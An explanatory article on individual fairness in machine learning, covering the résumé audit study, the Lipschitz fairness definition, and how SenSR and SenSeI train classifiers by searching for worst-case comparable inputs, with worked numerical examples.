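# Training individually fair models by searching for the worst comparable pair

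## What does it mean to treat comparable people alike?

Individual fairness requires a machine-learning model to give similar outputs to people who are comparable for the task at hand. Companies use such models to sort job applications, score borrowers and flag abusive comments, and a model that learns from past decisions can pick up any prejudice in them. Since about 2019, researchers have worked on a family of training methods that enforce individual fairness directly. At each training step, a program searches for an input comparable to a real one on which the current model does worst, then corrects the model there. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the principle to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, and economists had tested whether human employers followed it well before anyone tried to train a model to do so.

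### One résumé, two names

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 fictitious résumés, which they made by altering real ones from job sites. They randomly gave half the résumés names common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other half names common among African-Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and the others 6.45%, a ratio of 1.5, which is the source of the well-known figure of "50% more callbacks". They estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of work experience.

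The random draw makes this convincing. Earlier studies had coached pairs of actors to behave alike and sent them to job interviews, but critics could always point to some remaining difference between the two people. Here the same résumé went out sometimes with one kind of name and sometimes with the other, so a gap too large for chance can only come from the names. Two versions of a résumé that differ only in the name form a *comparable pair*, meaning two inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter for the task. Race is the *sensitive attribute* in this case, a feature that should not affect the output.

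Bertrand and Mullainathan list several limits of their experiment. They measured callbacks but not job offers or wages. A name only suggests race, and some employers may not have noticed. Also, no employer saw the same résumé under both names, because that would have revealed the experiment, so the 50% difference is an average over many employers. With a model, one can feed in both versions and compare the outputs.

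### The definition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle into an inequality. In the notation of the later training papers it reads:

$$d_y(h(x_1), h(x_2)) \le L \cdot d_x(x_1, x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two inputs, say two résumés as the model receives them. The model is $h$, and $h(x_1)$ is its output for the first résumé, perhaps the probability of an interview. The distance $d_y$ measures how far apart two outputs are, such as the absolute difference between two probabilities. The distance $d_x$ is the *fair metric*, which is small exactly when two inputs are comparable. The Lipschitz constant $L$, which is zero or more, sets how much the outputs may differ per unit of distance between the inputs.

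With $L = 1$, two applicants at distance 0.02 may get interview probabilities at most two percentage points apart. At distance 0 they must get the same probability. At distance 1 the inequality imposes no limit, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Dwork and colleagues worked with probabilities because a model that answers only yes or no has to switch from one answer to the other somewhere, and nearly identical applicants on either side of that point get opposite answers.

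Rothblum and Yona (2018) point out in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that a model that gives everyone the same score satisfies the inequality perfectly, so the requirement only becomes interesting when the model must also be accurate. The inequality also doesn't determine who should do well. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a metric that measures creditworthiness. One advertiser might use it to reach people with poor credit and another to reach people with good credit, and both could be fair.

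Nearly all the moral content is therefore in $d_x$. Dwork and colleagues wanted this metric to be public and open to dispute, and imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would supply it. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. Many tasks have no widely accepted metric, and for some years people dismissed individual fairness as impractical for that reason. Later work tries to estimate the metric from data or human judgments.

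Dwork and colleagues wrote of "similar" individuals. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, prefer "comparable", which is more exact. Two people with a small $d_x$ between them may still differ in race, gender and name, which the metric should ignore. People can also look similar on paper without being comparable. Two nurses' résumés may be identical except for the line about a licence, so the texts are very similar, but the nurses are not at all comparable for a hospital's purposes.

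### Equal rates, unequal treatment

By then, most research on fair machine learning compared groups instead. *Group fairness* requires some statistic to be equal across groups. In hiring, this could be the share of applicants the model invites, or the true positive rate, which is the share of qualified applicants it invites. Suppose four people apply for a job and all four are qualified.

| Applicant | Group | Experience | Decision |
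|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | sales | invite |
| 2 | A | clerical | reject |
| 3 | B | sales | reject |
| 4 | B | clerical | invite |

The model invites half of group A and half of group B, and because everyone is qualified, the true positive rate is also one half in both. An auditor who looks only at these rates would miss that applicants 1 and 3, who have the same experience and differ only in group, got opposite answers. The same is true of applicants 2 and 4. Each of the four would have received the opposite answer if they had belonged to the other group.

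Dwork and colleagues describe worse cases. A firm could deliberately invite the weaker candidates from a minority, at the same rate as everyone else, and later cite their poor performance as a reason to stop. A firm could also pick weaker candidates out of ignorance. If the most talented people in one community go into engineering and those in another go into finance, a firm that looks for talent among economists everywhere will pick the wrong people from the first community, even though its rates stay equal.

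Conversely, a model can satisfy individual fairness and still treat two groups very differently. Suppose the metric follows credit scores, and most of group A has low scores while most of group B has high ones. The two groups are then far apart, so the inequality hardly restricts how differently the model treats them. Dwork and colleagues showed that when $L = 1$ and no distance exceeds 1, the largest possible gap between the groups' acceptance rates equals the smallest average distance that the members of one group must be moved to make its distribution match the other's. If the distributions already match, individual fairness guarantees equal acceptance rates. Otherwise, the choice of metric determines how large the gap can be in a model that still counts as fair.

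Group rates are also far easier to check. To watch a hiring model in use, an auditor needs a few running totals: how many people from each group applied, and how many the model invited. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built software that watches for violations of individual fairness instead, and their monitor has to store every past decision, because each new applicant might turn out to be comparable to any earlier one. After 100,000 decisions that makes about five billion pairs. (They use search structures that avoid going through every pair, though the old decisions still have to stay in memory.)

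Individual fairness depends on how a model treats comparable people, so no single decision is fair or unfair in this sense. If a model gives an applicant a 40% probability of an interview, an auditor can't judge whether that is fair without knowing what a comparable applicant got. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) explains that a violation generally involves a set of program runs and can't be found by examining each run in isolation. *CertiFair* (2022) contrasts this with ordinary robustness, where one altered input that changes the answer is enough to show that the model isn't robust. Checking fairness across all inputs requires searching over pairs of inputs.

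The second member of a comparable pair may never appear, so someone has to construct it. Gupta and colleagues prove that one violation among the decisions seen so far shows that the model is unfair, but finding no violations shows very little, because the applicant who would reveal one may not have applied yet.

### What a list of swaps can test

The easiest way to make a comparable pair is to use a *fixed swap list*, which sets out in advance which words or attribute values to exchange. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) did this for models that detect toxic comments. One such model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. The paper's list had 50 terms for identity groups. A program replaces each listed term in a comment with each of the other 49, and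 the average change in the model's score measures how much the score depends on which group is named. The same pairs can be used in training. One of the paper's methods, counterfactual logit pairing, penalises differences in the model's raw scores between a text and its swapped version.

The résumé study also used a swap list of names. *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) describes the study as a test of just one of the possible rules for turning a résumé into its counterpart.

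That is also the weakness, because a comment that contains none of the 50 terms produces no pair, so the model's treatment of any slang word or surname in it goes untested. Single swaps also can't make changes that involve several words at once. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", but a single swap turns the first sentence into "Jews go to church". Some swaps produce pairs that should not get equal scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not.

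The most serious gap concerns features that stand in for the sensitive attribute. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that deleting race from the data is too permissive a rule, because a zip code can carry much of the same information. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding, and their best-known case is redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or are people of colour. A swap list has the same problem, since it changes only the listed word. In the résumé study, Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned postal addresses at random, independently of the names, and found that an address in a wealthier or whiter neighbourhood drew more callbacks. If an employer had ignored names but rejected every application from a black neighbourhood, comparing Emily with Lakisha would have shown no difference in callbacks.

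### Searching for the pair instead

Alternatively, the training program itself can look for the damaging counterpart. Understanding how this works requires a few basics of machine learning.

A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. It is close to zero if the model gives the correct label a high probability, and large if the probability is low. In a *gradient step*, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then changes all the parameters slightly in the directions that reduce it. Training consists of many such steps.

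An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word or a longer text, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Yurochkin and colleagues represented each word with 300 numbers and each sentence with the average of its words' embeddings. They trained a small network on these embeddings to tell positive words such as "smart" from negative ones such as "anxiety", and then gave it first names. It tended to classify names typical of white Americans as positive, but it classified the median African-American name as negative. The labels in the training data were about sentiment, so the association must have come largely from the embeddings.

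When the input is a list of numbers, a program can also hold the parameters fixed and use the gradient to find which change to the *input* would raise the loss fastest. Researchers first used this to fool image classifiers, with changes to a picture too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial training* uses the same method to defend against such attacks. For each training example, the program first finds a small change that raises the loss a lot, then takes the gradient step on the changed example with its original label.

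Yurochkin and colleagues keep this procedure but redefine what counts as small. The search can move an input far in directions to which the fair metric assigns no distance, such as from one first name towards another, but is penalized for movement in any other direction. Their method, SenSR (Sensitive Subspace Robustness), repeats the search against the current model at every training step. Unlike a fixed swap list, the worst counterpart usually changes during training, because each correction changes the model and may move its weak spot.

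All of this still depends on the metric. If $d_x$ treats a zip code as a legitimate difference between applicants, the search is penalised for changing it and will mostly leave it alone, so the employer who rejects whole neighbourhoods passes the test again. The search can also end at a point between words that corresponds to no text anyone could write. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) raises a related objection to the definition itself, which covers every possible input, including many that could not plausibly represent a real person. It adds that even a plausible input may describe the person badly.

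## How does the search find the most damaging comparable input?

Yurochkin and colleagues, who presented SenSR at the ICLR conference in 2020, base the method on an imagined auditor who suspects a hiring model of bias. Like the economists with their fictitious résumés, she edits applications in ways that should not matter and checks whether the model does worse on the edited versions. The economists chose a single edit in advance, changing the name, but she may edit each application differently and looks for the set of edits that damages the model's performance most.

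### What the auditor may do

The auditor has $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ (say, whether a recruiter invited the person). If she could edit freely, she could remove the licence from a qualified nurse's résumé, keep the label "invite", and blame the model for rejecting it. She therefore has a *movement budget*, written $\epsilon$, which limits how far she may move the inputs on average. The fair metric measures the movement:

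$$d_x^2(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^\top \Sigma\, (x_1 - x_2)$$

The term $x_1 - x_2$ is the list of differences between the two inputs, feature by feature, and the matrix $\Sigma$ sets how much each direction counts. Suppose an input has only two features, merit and a sensitive attribute. If $\Sigma$ has a 1 for merit and zeros everywhere else, the formula gives the squared difference in merit, and the sensitive attribute drops out. The directions that drop out form the *sensitive subspace*. With word embeddings, such a direction usually mixes hundreds of features, but the arithmetic is the same. (Yurochkin and colleagues print this formula with a misplaced exponent. The version here is the one that fits the rest of their method.)

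The auditor also needs a way to add up the movements of a whole dataset. SenSR uses a *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least cost of moving one distribution's mass so that it becomes another. It is common to picture the distributions as two heaps of sand, where the cost depends on how much sand has to travel and how far. In SenSR, moving an example costs

$$c\big((x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2)\big) = \begin{cases} d_x^2(x_1,x_2) & \text{if } y_1 = y_2 \\ \infty & \text{if } y_1 \neq y_2 \end{cases}$$

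The infinite cost of changing a label stops the auditor from raising the loss the easiest way, by relabeling strong applicants as rejects. Changing only the sensitive attribute uses none of her budget. Any other change uses some of it, and she can divide the budget unevenly among applications. With 100 applications and $\epsilon = 0.05$, she can move every application by a squared distance of 0.05, or move one of them by 5 and leave the other 99 where they are.

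If $P_n$ stands for the observed data, $W$ for this fair Wasserstein distance and $\ell(x,y)$ for the model's loss, the auditor's problem is

$$\max_{P:\; W(P, P_n) \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\,[\ell(x, y)]$$

She looks for the dataset with the highest average loss among all those within the allowed distance of the observed data. Yurochkin and colleagues call a model $(\epsilon, \delta)$-*distributionally robustly fair* if this maximum is at most $\delta$. SenSR trains the model to minimize this maximum. This is a case of *distributionally robust optimization*, which means training for the lowest loss on the worst data distribution within a set distance of the observed one.

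With a Wasserstein distance, an auditor can create applications that nobody sent, which she has to do whenever the data lacks the second member of a comparable pair. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), which worked out most of the mathematics that SenSR uses, points out that some other popular measures of distance between distributions suit cases where the set of possible data points is fixed. With one of those measures, she could only give more weight to some of the applications she already had.

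The definition concerns an average, so a model could treat one person very unfairly and still have a low $\delta$. If one applicant in a thousand has a comparable version on which the loss jumps from 0.1 to 3, that adds less than 0.003 to the average. Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor detects only aggregate violations of individual fairness.

### One search per example

As it stands, the auditor's problem is hopeless to solve directly, because she would have to search through all possible datasets. The way out is to replace the budget with a price. She may now move inputs as far as she likes but pays $\lambda$ for each unit of squared distance. This *price of movement* splits the problem into separate searches, one for each example:

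$$\max_{P:\; W(P, P_n) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,y)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\epsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x}\big[\ell(x, y_i) - \lambda\, d_x^2(x, x_i)\big] \right\}$$

It is easy to check that the right-hand side of this equation is at least as large as the left for any $\lambda \ge 0$. For any dataset within the budget, the average squared distance moved is at most $\epsilon$, so adding $\lambda\epsilon$ minus $\lambda$ times that average to the average loss can't lower it. The result equals $\lambda\epsilon$ plus the average, over the examples, of the loss minus $\lambda$ times the squared distance, and no term in that average can exceed its own maximum. Showing that the two sides are equal at the best $\lambda$ is harder, but this is a known duality theorem, and Sinha and colleagues include an alternative proof for convex costs.

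The label $y_i$ stays fixed inside each search because changing it carries an infinite penalty. The $x$ that the search selects for example $i$ is its *worst-case comparable input*. It may be only approximately comparable, since the search may also have moved it slightly in directions that affect comparability.

Yurochkin and colleagues call the rule that sends each example to its worst-case input the *unfair map*, because it shows where in the feature space the model goes wrong. Their MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab article *SenSR* (2019) illustrates it with a toy dataset containing two classes and two groups of people, a large group on the left of the plot and a small one on the right. An ordinary logistic regression fits mainly the large group, so the line separating the classes is tilted, and people at the same vertical position on the plot can get different answers depending on whether they are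 on the left or right. The unfair map shifts points from the small group towards the large one. SenSR's classifier treats both groups identically.

### A worked example

A model with two features is enough to see every step. Let $m$ be an applicant's merit and $s$ a sensitive attribute between −1 and 1. The model is a logistic regression with the raw score, or logit,

$$2m + 1.5s$$

and it turns this score into a probability of "invite" with the formula $1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$. The metric ignores $s$, so the squared distance between two applicants is just the squared difference in merit. Take an applicant with $m = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ whom the recruiter invited. The logit is 2.5, the model gives a 92% probability of an invitation, and the loss, $\log(1+e^{-2.5})$, is 0.079. In ordinary training this example would look like a success.

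The table gives the value of "loss minus price times distance" for this applicant and three altered versions, with $\lambda = 2$.

| Input | Merit $m$ | Sensitive $s$ | Loss | Squared distance | Loss − 2 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.079 | 0 | 0.079 |
| Only $s$ flipped | 0.5 | −1 | 0.974 | 0 | 0.974 |
| Result of the full search | 0.11 | −1 | 1.53 | 0.153 | 1.22 |
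| Moved too far | −0.5 | −1 | 2.58 | 1 | 0.58 |

Flipping $s$ is free and raises the loss more than twelvefold. The probability of an invitation drops from 92% to 38% for someone with exactly the same merit. A fixed swap list with an entry for $s$ would have found that pair too. The full search continues and also lowers the merit, as long as each further reduction adds more to the loss than it costs. It stops where the two balance. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

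$$m = 0.5 - \frac{1-p}{\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability of "invite" at the new point. At $s = -1$ and $\lambda = 2$ the solution is $m \approx 0.11$. Beyond that, the loss keeps rising but the price rises faster, as the last row of the table shows.

A model may reasonably score an applicant with merit 0.11 differently from one with merit 0.5. If $\epsilon$ were zero, the search could make only the free move, which leaves merit unchanged. A small positive budget makes some allowance for a slightly wrong metric, for example one whose sensitive directions are a little off, but it also trains the model to keep predicting "invite" for a somewhat weaker applicant. The larger the budget, the more SenSR trains the model to disregard legitimate differences.

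### Changing the price, then the model

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so SenSR adjusts it during training. In the dual formula, the slope with respect to $\lambda$ is $\epsilon$ minus the average squared distance that the inputs moved. A gradient step on the price with step size $\alpha$ is therefore

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda - \alpha\,(\epsilon - \text{average squared distance})\big\}$$

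The penalty $\lambda$ rises if the inputs moved further than the budget allows, and falls otherwise. In the example, suppose the budget is $\epsilon = 0.05$, the step size is 1, and the applicant is the whole dataset. The search used 0.153, so $\lambda$ rises from 2 to about 2.10, which is still too low. If the model stayed the same, $\lambda$ would have to reach about 3.2 before the search kept to its budget, and the worst-case input would then have a merit of 0.28 and a loss of about 1.27. In practice the model also changes at every step, so the $\lambda$ needed to meet the budget changes too.

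The training program then computes the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input, with the original label "invite", and uses it to update the model's weights. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on $s$ falls from 1.5 to about 1.11, and the weight on merit rises from 2 to 2.04. The two versions of the applicant that differ only in $s$ now get probabilities of 89% and 48%, instead of 92% and 38%.

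An ordinary training step on the unaltered applicant would instead have raised the weight on $s$ from 1.5 to 1.54. This applicant had $s = 1$ and the label "invite", so a higher weight on $s$ improves the prediction.

The correction treats the worst-case input as fixed, although that input also depends on the weights. This is valid because the small shift in the worst-case input has no first-order effect on the maximum, just as a small sideways step at the top of a hill hardly changes the height. Sinha and colleagues prove this for searches that have a single, well-rounded peak.

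Put together, one round of SenSR goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of training examples.
2. For each one, it searches for the input with the highest loss minus price times squared distance, and keeps the label.
3. It compares the average squared distance with $\epsilon$ and updates $\lambda$.
4. It takes a gradient step on the model's weights, using the inputs from the search.

The search can go far over its distance budget if the penalty on distance starts too low. IBM later published a version of SenSR in inFairness, a fairness library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, and *Source code for inFairness.fairalgo.sensr* sets the starting penalty to 1.0. That would be much too low in the worked example. The search would push merit down to −0.41, a squared distance of 0.83, more than sixteen times the budget. The program would then train the model to invite a person with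 clearly negative merit, and the weight on merit would fall from 2 to 1.81. The penalty would jump to 1.78 straight afterwards, so the damage from the first rounds need not last. How serious this is depends on the scale of the features and the loss.

### The search in the original code

For a neural network, there is no equation to solve for the formula's maximum, as there was for $m$, so the program moves towards it by taking many small gradient steps on the input.

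Yurochkin and colleagues' code searches in two stages. The first moves the input only within the sensitive subspace, where movement is not penalized. The second starts from the result and moves the input in all directions, with the penalty for distance. In the worked example, the first stage takes the applicant from $s = 1$ to $s = -1$, and the second lowers merit from 0.5 to 0.11.

The stages have separate step sizes because the distances can be very different. Here the search moves $s$ by 2 units and $m$ by 0.39. If a program used a single small step size for every stage and moved $s$ by 0.01 in each of 50 steps, the search would end at $s = 0.5$, where the loss for an applicant with unchanged merit is only 0.16. The program would then correct the model for a nearly harmless input, and training would differ little from ordinary training. This mistake would be easy to miss because the search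 would still run without error and return an answer.

Yurochkin and colleagues discuss badly chosen step sizes in their appendix, and the way the search works explains why they matter. If the steps in the first stage are too large, they can carry an input far outside the region where any real name or sentence lies. The example stops $s$ at −1, but a sensitive direction among word embeddings has no natural end. Movement along it adds no distance under the metric, so raising $\lambda$ doesn't limit the search either. The program then corrects the model on inputs it will never receive in use.

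In the second stage, the step size interacts with $\lambda$. If the steps are too small, the inputs never use up the budget, so $\lambda$ falls each round, possibly to zero, and no longer controls anything. If they are too large, the search overshoots the peak. In the worked example, plain gradient steps on $m$ with a step size of 0.5 settle at the right point when $\lambda = 2$. When $\lambda = 3$, the peak is sharper, and with the same step size each step lands further from it than the one before. The inputs end up far away, which the program treats as exceeding the budget, so it raises $\lambda$ and makes the peak sharper still. A user who sees $\lambda$ climb without limit may think that the model is very unfair, when the real cause is the step size.

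IBM's library appears to simplify the search. Its documentation page for the search routine, *inFairness.auditor.sensr_auditor module*, lists a single step count and step size, with no separate setting for the sensitive subspace. It also lists limits of −0.1 and 0.1 for noise. In the source code IBM published for SenSeI, a related method, the program uses such noise to give each input a small random shift, freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the shift. Someone who runs SenSR from the library is therefore probably not using quite the same search as in the original experiments, and should check how far the inputs move along the sensitive directions.

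The library computes its training loss only on the worst-case inputs. This can mislead the many users who stop training when the loss on a held-out validation set no longer improves. According to the documentation for AIF360, a fairness toolkit that offers IBM's version of SenSR, the validation loss leaves out the fairness part and shouldn't be used to decide when to stop. In the worked example, the validation loss for the original applicant would rise from 0.079 to 0.112 after the correction, even though the model had become fairer.

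### Roots in adversarial training

According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, the researchers were looking for a way to generalise guarantees of individual fairness while also attending a reading group on adversarial robustness. They noticed that a comparable version of a résumé could play the same role as a subtly altered picture in an attack on an image classifier.

Most adversarial training at the time followed the recipe that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had set out. They wrote it as one problem inside another:

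$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is the attack, which looks for the worst change $\delta$ to the input within the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. The outer problem chooses the weights $\theta$ so that even this change does little harm. In their experiments, every pixel could change by up to a fixed small amount. SenSR has the same inner and outer problems and the same training step.

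Sinha and colleagues contributed the average budget, the penalty on distance, and the argument that turns a search over distributions into one search per example. They also treated examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, since an attacker usually alters an example's features and not its label. Their experiments used ordinary squared distance, which weights all features equally. Yurochkin and colleagues replaced this with the fair metric, so the mathematical novelty of SenSR's search lies mostly in one matrix, $\Sigma$. But the new metric changes the purpose of the search. An attack on an image has to be too small for people to notice, whereas a change of name or gender on a résumé can be obvious and still count as zero distance.

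That change also weakens a guarantee. Sinha and colleagues show that if the loss is smooth and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large enough, each search has a single peak, and climbing is certain to reach it. This is because the penalty's downward curve outweighs any upward curve in the loss. In the worked example, this holds for merit as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. But their proof requires the penalty to curve in every direction, and the fair metric is flat along the sensitive ones, so the penalty adds no curvature there however large $\lambda$ is. This does no harm with a logistic regression, because the loss only rises as $s$ falls and the worst point is always at the end of the range. A neural network's loss can have several peaks along a sensitive direction, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest.

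Even without the flat directions, finding the exact worst input can be infeasible. Sinha and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, common units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. No known method is sure to solve it in reasonable time for every such network. The difficulty comes from the ReLU's kink at zero, and smooth units avoid it when the penalty for moving away from the original input is high enough. For one image classifier with smooth units, Sinha and colleagues found that the function being searched had a single peak for 98% of the training examples.

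Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters. For five images from each of two standard datasets, they started the search from 100,000 random points around each image. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that a gradient search finds roughly the worst loss that any gradient-based method could find, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for SenSR, because their searches covered a small box around each image, while the sensitive subspace can allow very long moves, and the losses could be less uniform over such distances.

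The search also slows training. Sinha and colleagues report that their training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, and each search in their experiments had 15 steps. SenSR slows training in a similar way, because every search step needs its own gradient calculation. More steps make the search more likely to find the real worst case, but each one adds training time.

### What happens if the labels are biased

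The inequality of Dwork and colleagues compares a model's outputs for two people. SenSR instead compares the output for each comparable input with the label in the training data. If the loss is small for all of them, every output is close to the label, so the outputs are close to each other. For example, if the loss is at most 0.1 for every comparable version of an applicant labeled "invite", the model gives each version at least a 90% probability of "invite", and these probabilities differ by at most ten percentage points. If the loss can be as high as 1, the probabilities can range from 37% to 100%. The worst-case loss therefore guarantees similar treatment only to the extent that the model predicts the labels accurately.

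Yurochkin and colleagues present this as an intended difference from the older definition. It rules out the trivial solution of giving everyone the same score. If every applicant gets a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69 on every example, so the model fails the new definition for any $\delta$ below 0.69.

It also means that the search changes $s$ only in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose a second applicant has the same merit of 0.5 but $s = -1$, and the recruiter also invited this person. The original model gives this applicant a probability of 38%, for a loss of 0.974. Switching to $s = 1$ would raise the probability to 92%, which shows that the model is unfair. But the switch would lower the loss, so the search leaves $s$ unchanged. The training step still reduces the weight on $s$, because the model is wrong about this applicant even with $s$ unchanged. However, an auditor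 who looked only at how far $s$ had moved would miss the unequal treatment.

All of this assumes the labels are right. Suppose 100 applicants are equally qualified and differ only in sex, and the labels come from a recruiter who judged the men accurately but underrated the women. The last column assumes the search can change only an applicant's sex.

| | Applicants | Labelled "invite" | Probability after ordinary training | Probability after SenSR |
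|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 60 | 75% | 65% |
| Women | 20 | 5 | 25% | 65% |

The worst-case version of an applicant labelled "invite" has whichever sex the model gives the lower probability of an invitation, while for an applicant labelled "reject" it has the sex with the higher probability. Any gap between the sexes can therefore only add to the loss, so training closes it. The best probability to give both sexes is the overall share of invitations, 65 out of 100.

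SenSR has removed the unequal treatment, but it has spread the effect of the prejudice over all the applicants. The model gives everyone a 65% probability of an invitation, while a recruiter without prejudice would have invited 75% of both groups. The size of this effect depends on the sizes of the groups. With 50 men and 50 women and the same invitation rates, the common probability would be 50%. Because comparable people have contradictory labels, the worst-case loss for the original applicants also can't fall below about 0.65, even for a model that treats them all alike. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high $\delta$ alone whether the model or the recruiter was unfair.

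According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's article, the challenge is to build systems that stay fair despite biases in the training data, since removing those biases by careful curation is impractical. SenSR does this for some biases. In the toy dataset, one group had too few members, and the search compensated by letting each example represent its counterparts in the other group. In the table, the search removed the difference between men and women but kept part of the error in the labels.

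The search can't remove a bias that never shows up between comparable people. Suppose the metric counts zip code as a real difference between applicants. The employer who rejects whole neighbourhoods then never gives two comparable applicants opposite labels, so a model can learn the employer's rule and still pass as fair with a very small $\delta$.

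## How do later methods change what is searched for and punished?

SenSR's search can overlook unequal treatment because it changes a sensitive attribute only in the direction that raises the loss. Yurochkin and Sun fixed this in SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance), which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2021. SenSeI searches for the comparable input on which the model's output differs most, whether or not the loss rises, and training penalises that difference. Two other papers at that conference extended the search to collections of decision trees and to models that rank people instead of classifying them, neither of which SenSR covers.

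### Comparing outputs instead of losses

SenSeI starts from a new measure of unfairness:

$$R(h) = \max_{\Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,X')\sim\Pi}\big[d_y(h(X),h(X'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(X,X')\sim\Pi}\big[d_x(X,X')\big]\le\epsilon$$

Here $\Pi$ is a way of pairing people with counterparts. The person $X$ comes from the real population, while the counterpart $X'$ can be any input, as long as the average distance between paired inputs is at most the budget $\epsilon$. $R(h)$ is the largest average change in output that such a pairing can produce. Yurochkin and Sun call a model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-*distributionally individually fair* if $R(h)\le\delta$.

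SenSeI's definition of fairness, unlike SenSR's, does not use labels. A model that gives everyone a 50% probability of an interview never changes its output, so $R(h)$ is zero and the model is perfectly fair by this definition, whatever the values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. The same model fails SenSR's definition for any $\delta$ below 0.69. Yurochkin and Sun acknowledge that a model can perform poorly and still be perfectly fair by their measure. In SenSeI, only the ordinary loss rewards accuracy.

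This separation helps when the labels are biased. In the earlier example of 100 equally qualified applicants, an auditor could tell from $R(h)$, but not from SenSR's worst-case loss, whether the model or the recruiter was unfair. If $d_y$ is the difference in probability, $R(h)$ is zero for a model that treats everyone alike and 0.5 for the ordinary model, which gives the men 75% and the women 25%.

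The two approaches also differ when a model chooses among more than two answers. Suppose a model reads a surgeon's biography and gives "surgeon" 60%, "physician" 30% and "nurse" 10%. With "he" changed to "she", it gives "surgeon" 60%, "physician" 10% and "nurse" 30%. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so it is 0.51 both times. SenSR's search therefore finds no increase in loss from the change, while SenSeI penalises the shift in probability from "physician" to "nurse".

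Yurochkin and Sun write that SenSeI's requirement is stronger than SenSR's and implies it. This is true if SenSR only requires similar losses on comparable inputs, as they describe it. But SenSR's formal definition caps the worst-case loss itself, and a constant model can exceed that cap while satisfying SenSeI's requirement. In *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021), Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues subtract the ordinary loss from the worst-case loss. This measure fits the looser description of SenSR better, and it is zero for a constant model.

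### A penalty with an adjustable weight

SenSeI trains the model to minimise

$$L(h) + \rho\, R(h)$$

where $L(h)$ is the ordinary average loss on the unaltered examples and the weight $\rho$ sets how much fairness counts against fit. As with SenSR, a duality theorem replaces the budget with a price $\lambda$ and splits $R(h)$ into one search per person:

$$R(h)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+\mathbb{E}_{X}\max_{x'}\big[d_y(h(X),h(x'))-\lambda\, d_x(X,x')\big]\Big\}$$

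A round of training follows SenSR's steps with two changes. In the search, the program looks for the counterpart that maximizes the change in output minus a multiplier times the distance. In the gradient step on the model's weights, it reduces the ordinary loss plus $\rho$ times the difference in output between each example and its counterpart.

The program needs labels only for the ordinary loss, so in principle the fairness penalty could also use applications that nobody has labelled.

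Unlike SenSR's search, this one can get stuck at its starting point. In their experiments, Yurochkin and Sun measured the change in output as the mean squared difference between the model's raw scores. If the search starts exactly at the person's own input, that difference is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the search never moves. This would explain why IBM's code for SenSeI first gives each input a small random shift.

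Comparing raw scores can also penalize a small change in probability as much as a large one. A fall from 92% to 38% and a fall from 99.9% to 98% are both differences of about 3 in raw score, so they receive the same penalty, although the second would rarely matter to an applicant.

The example of the biased recruiter, who invited 60 of the 80 men and 5 of the 20 women, shows what $\rho$ does. Here the search can change only an applicant's sex, and the penalty is the squared difference in raw score.

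| Weight $\rho$ | Probability for men | Probability for women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.02 | 70% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 59% |
| 1 | 65% | 64% |

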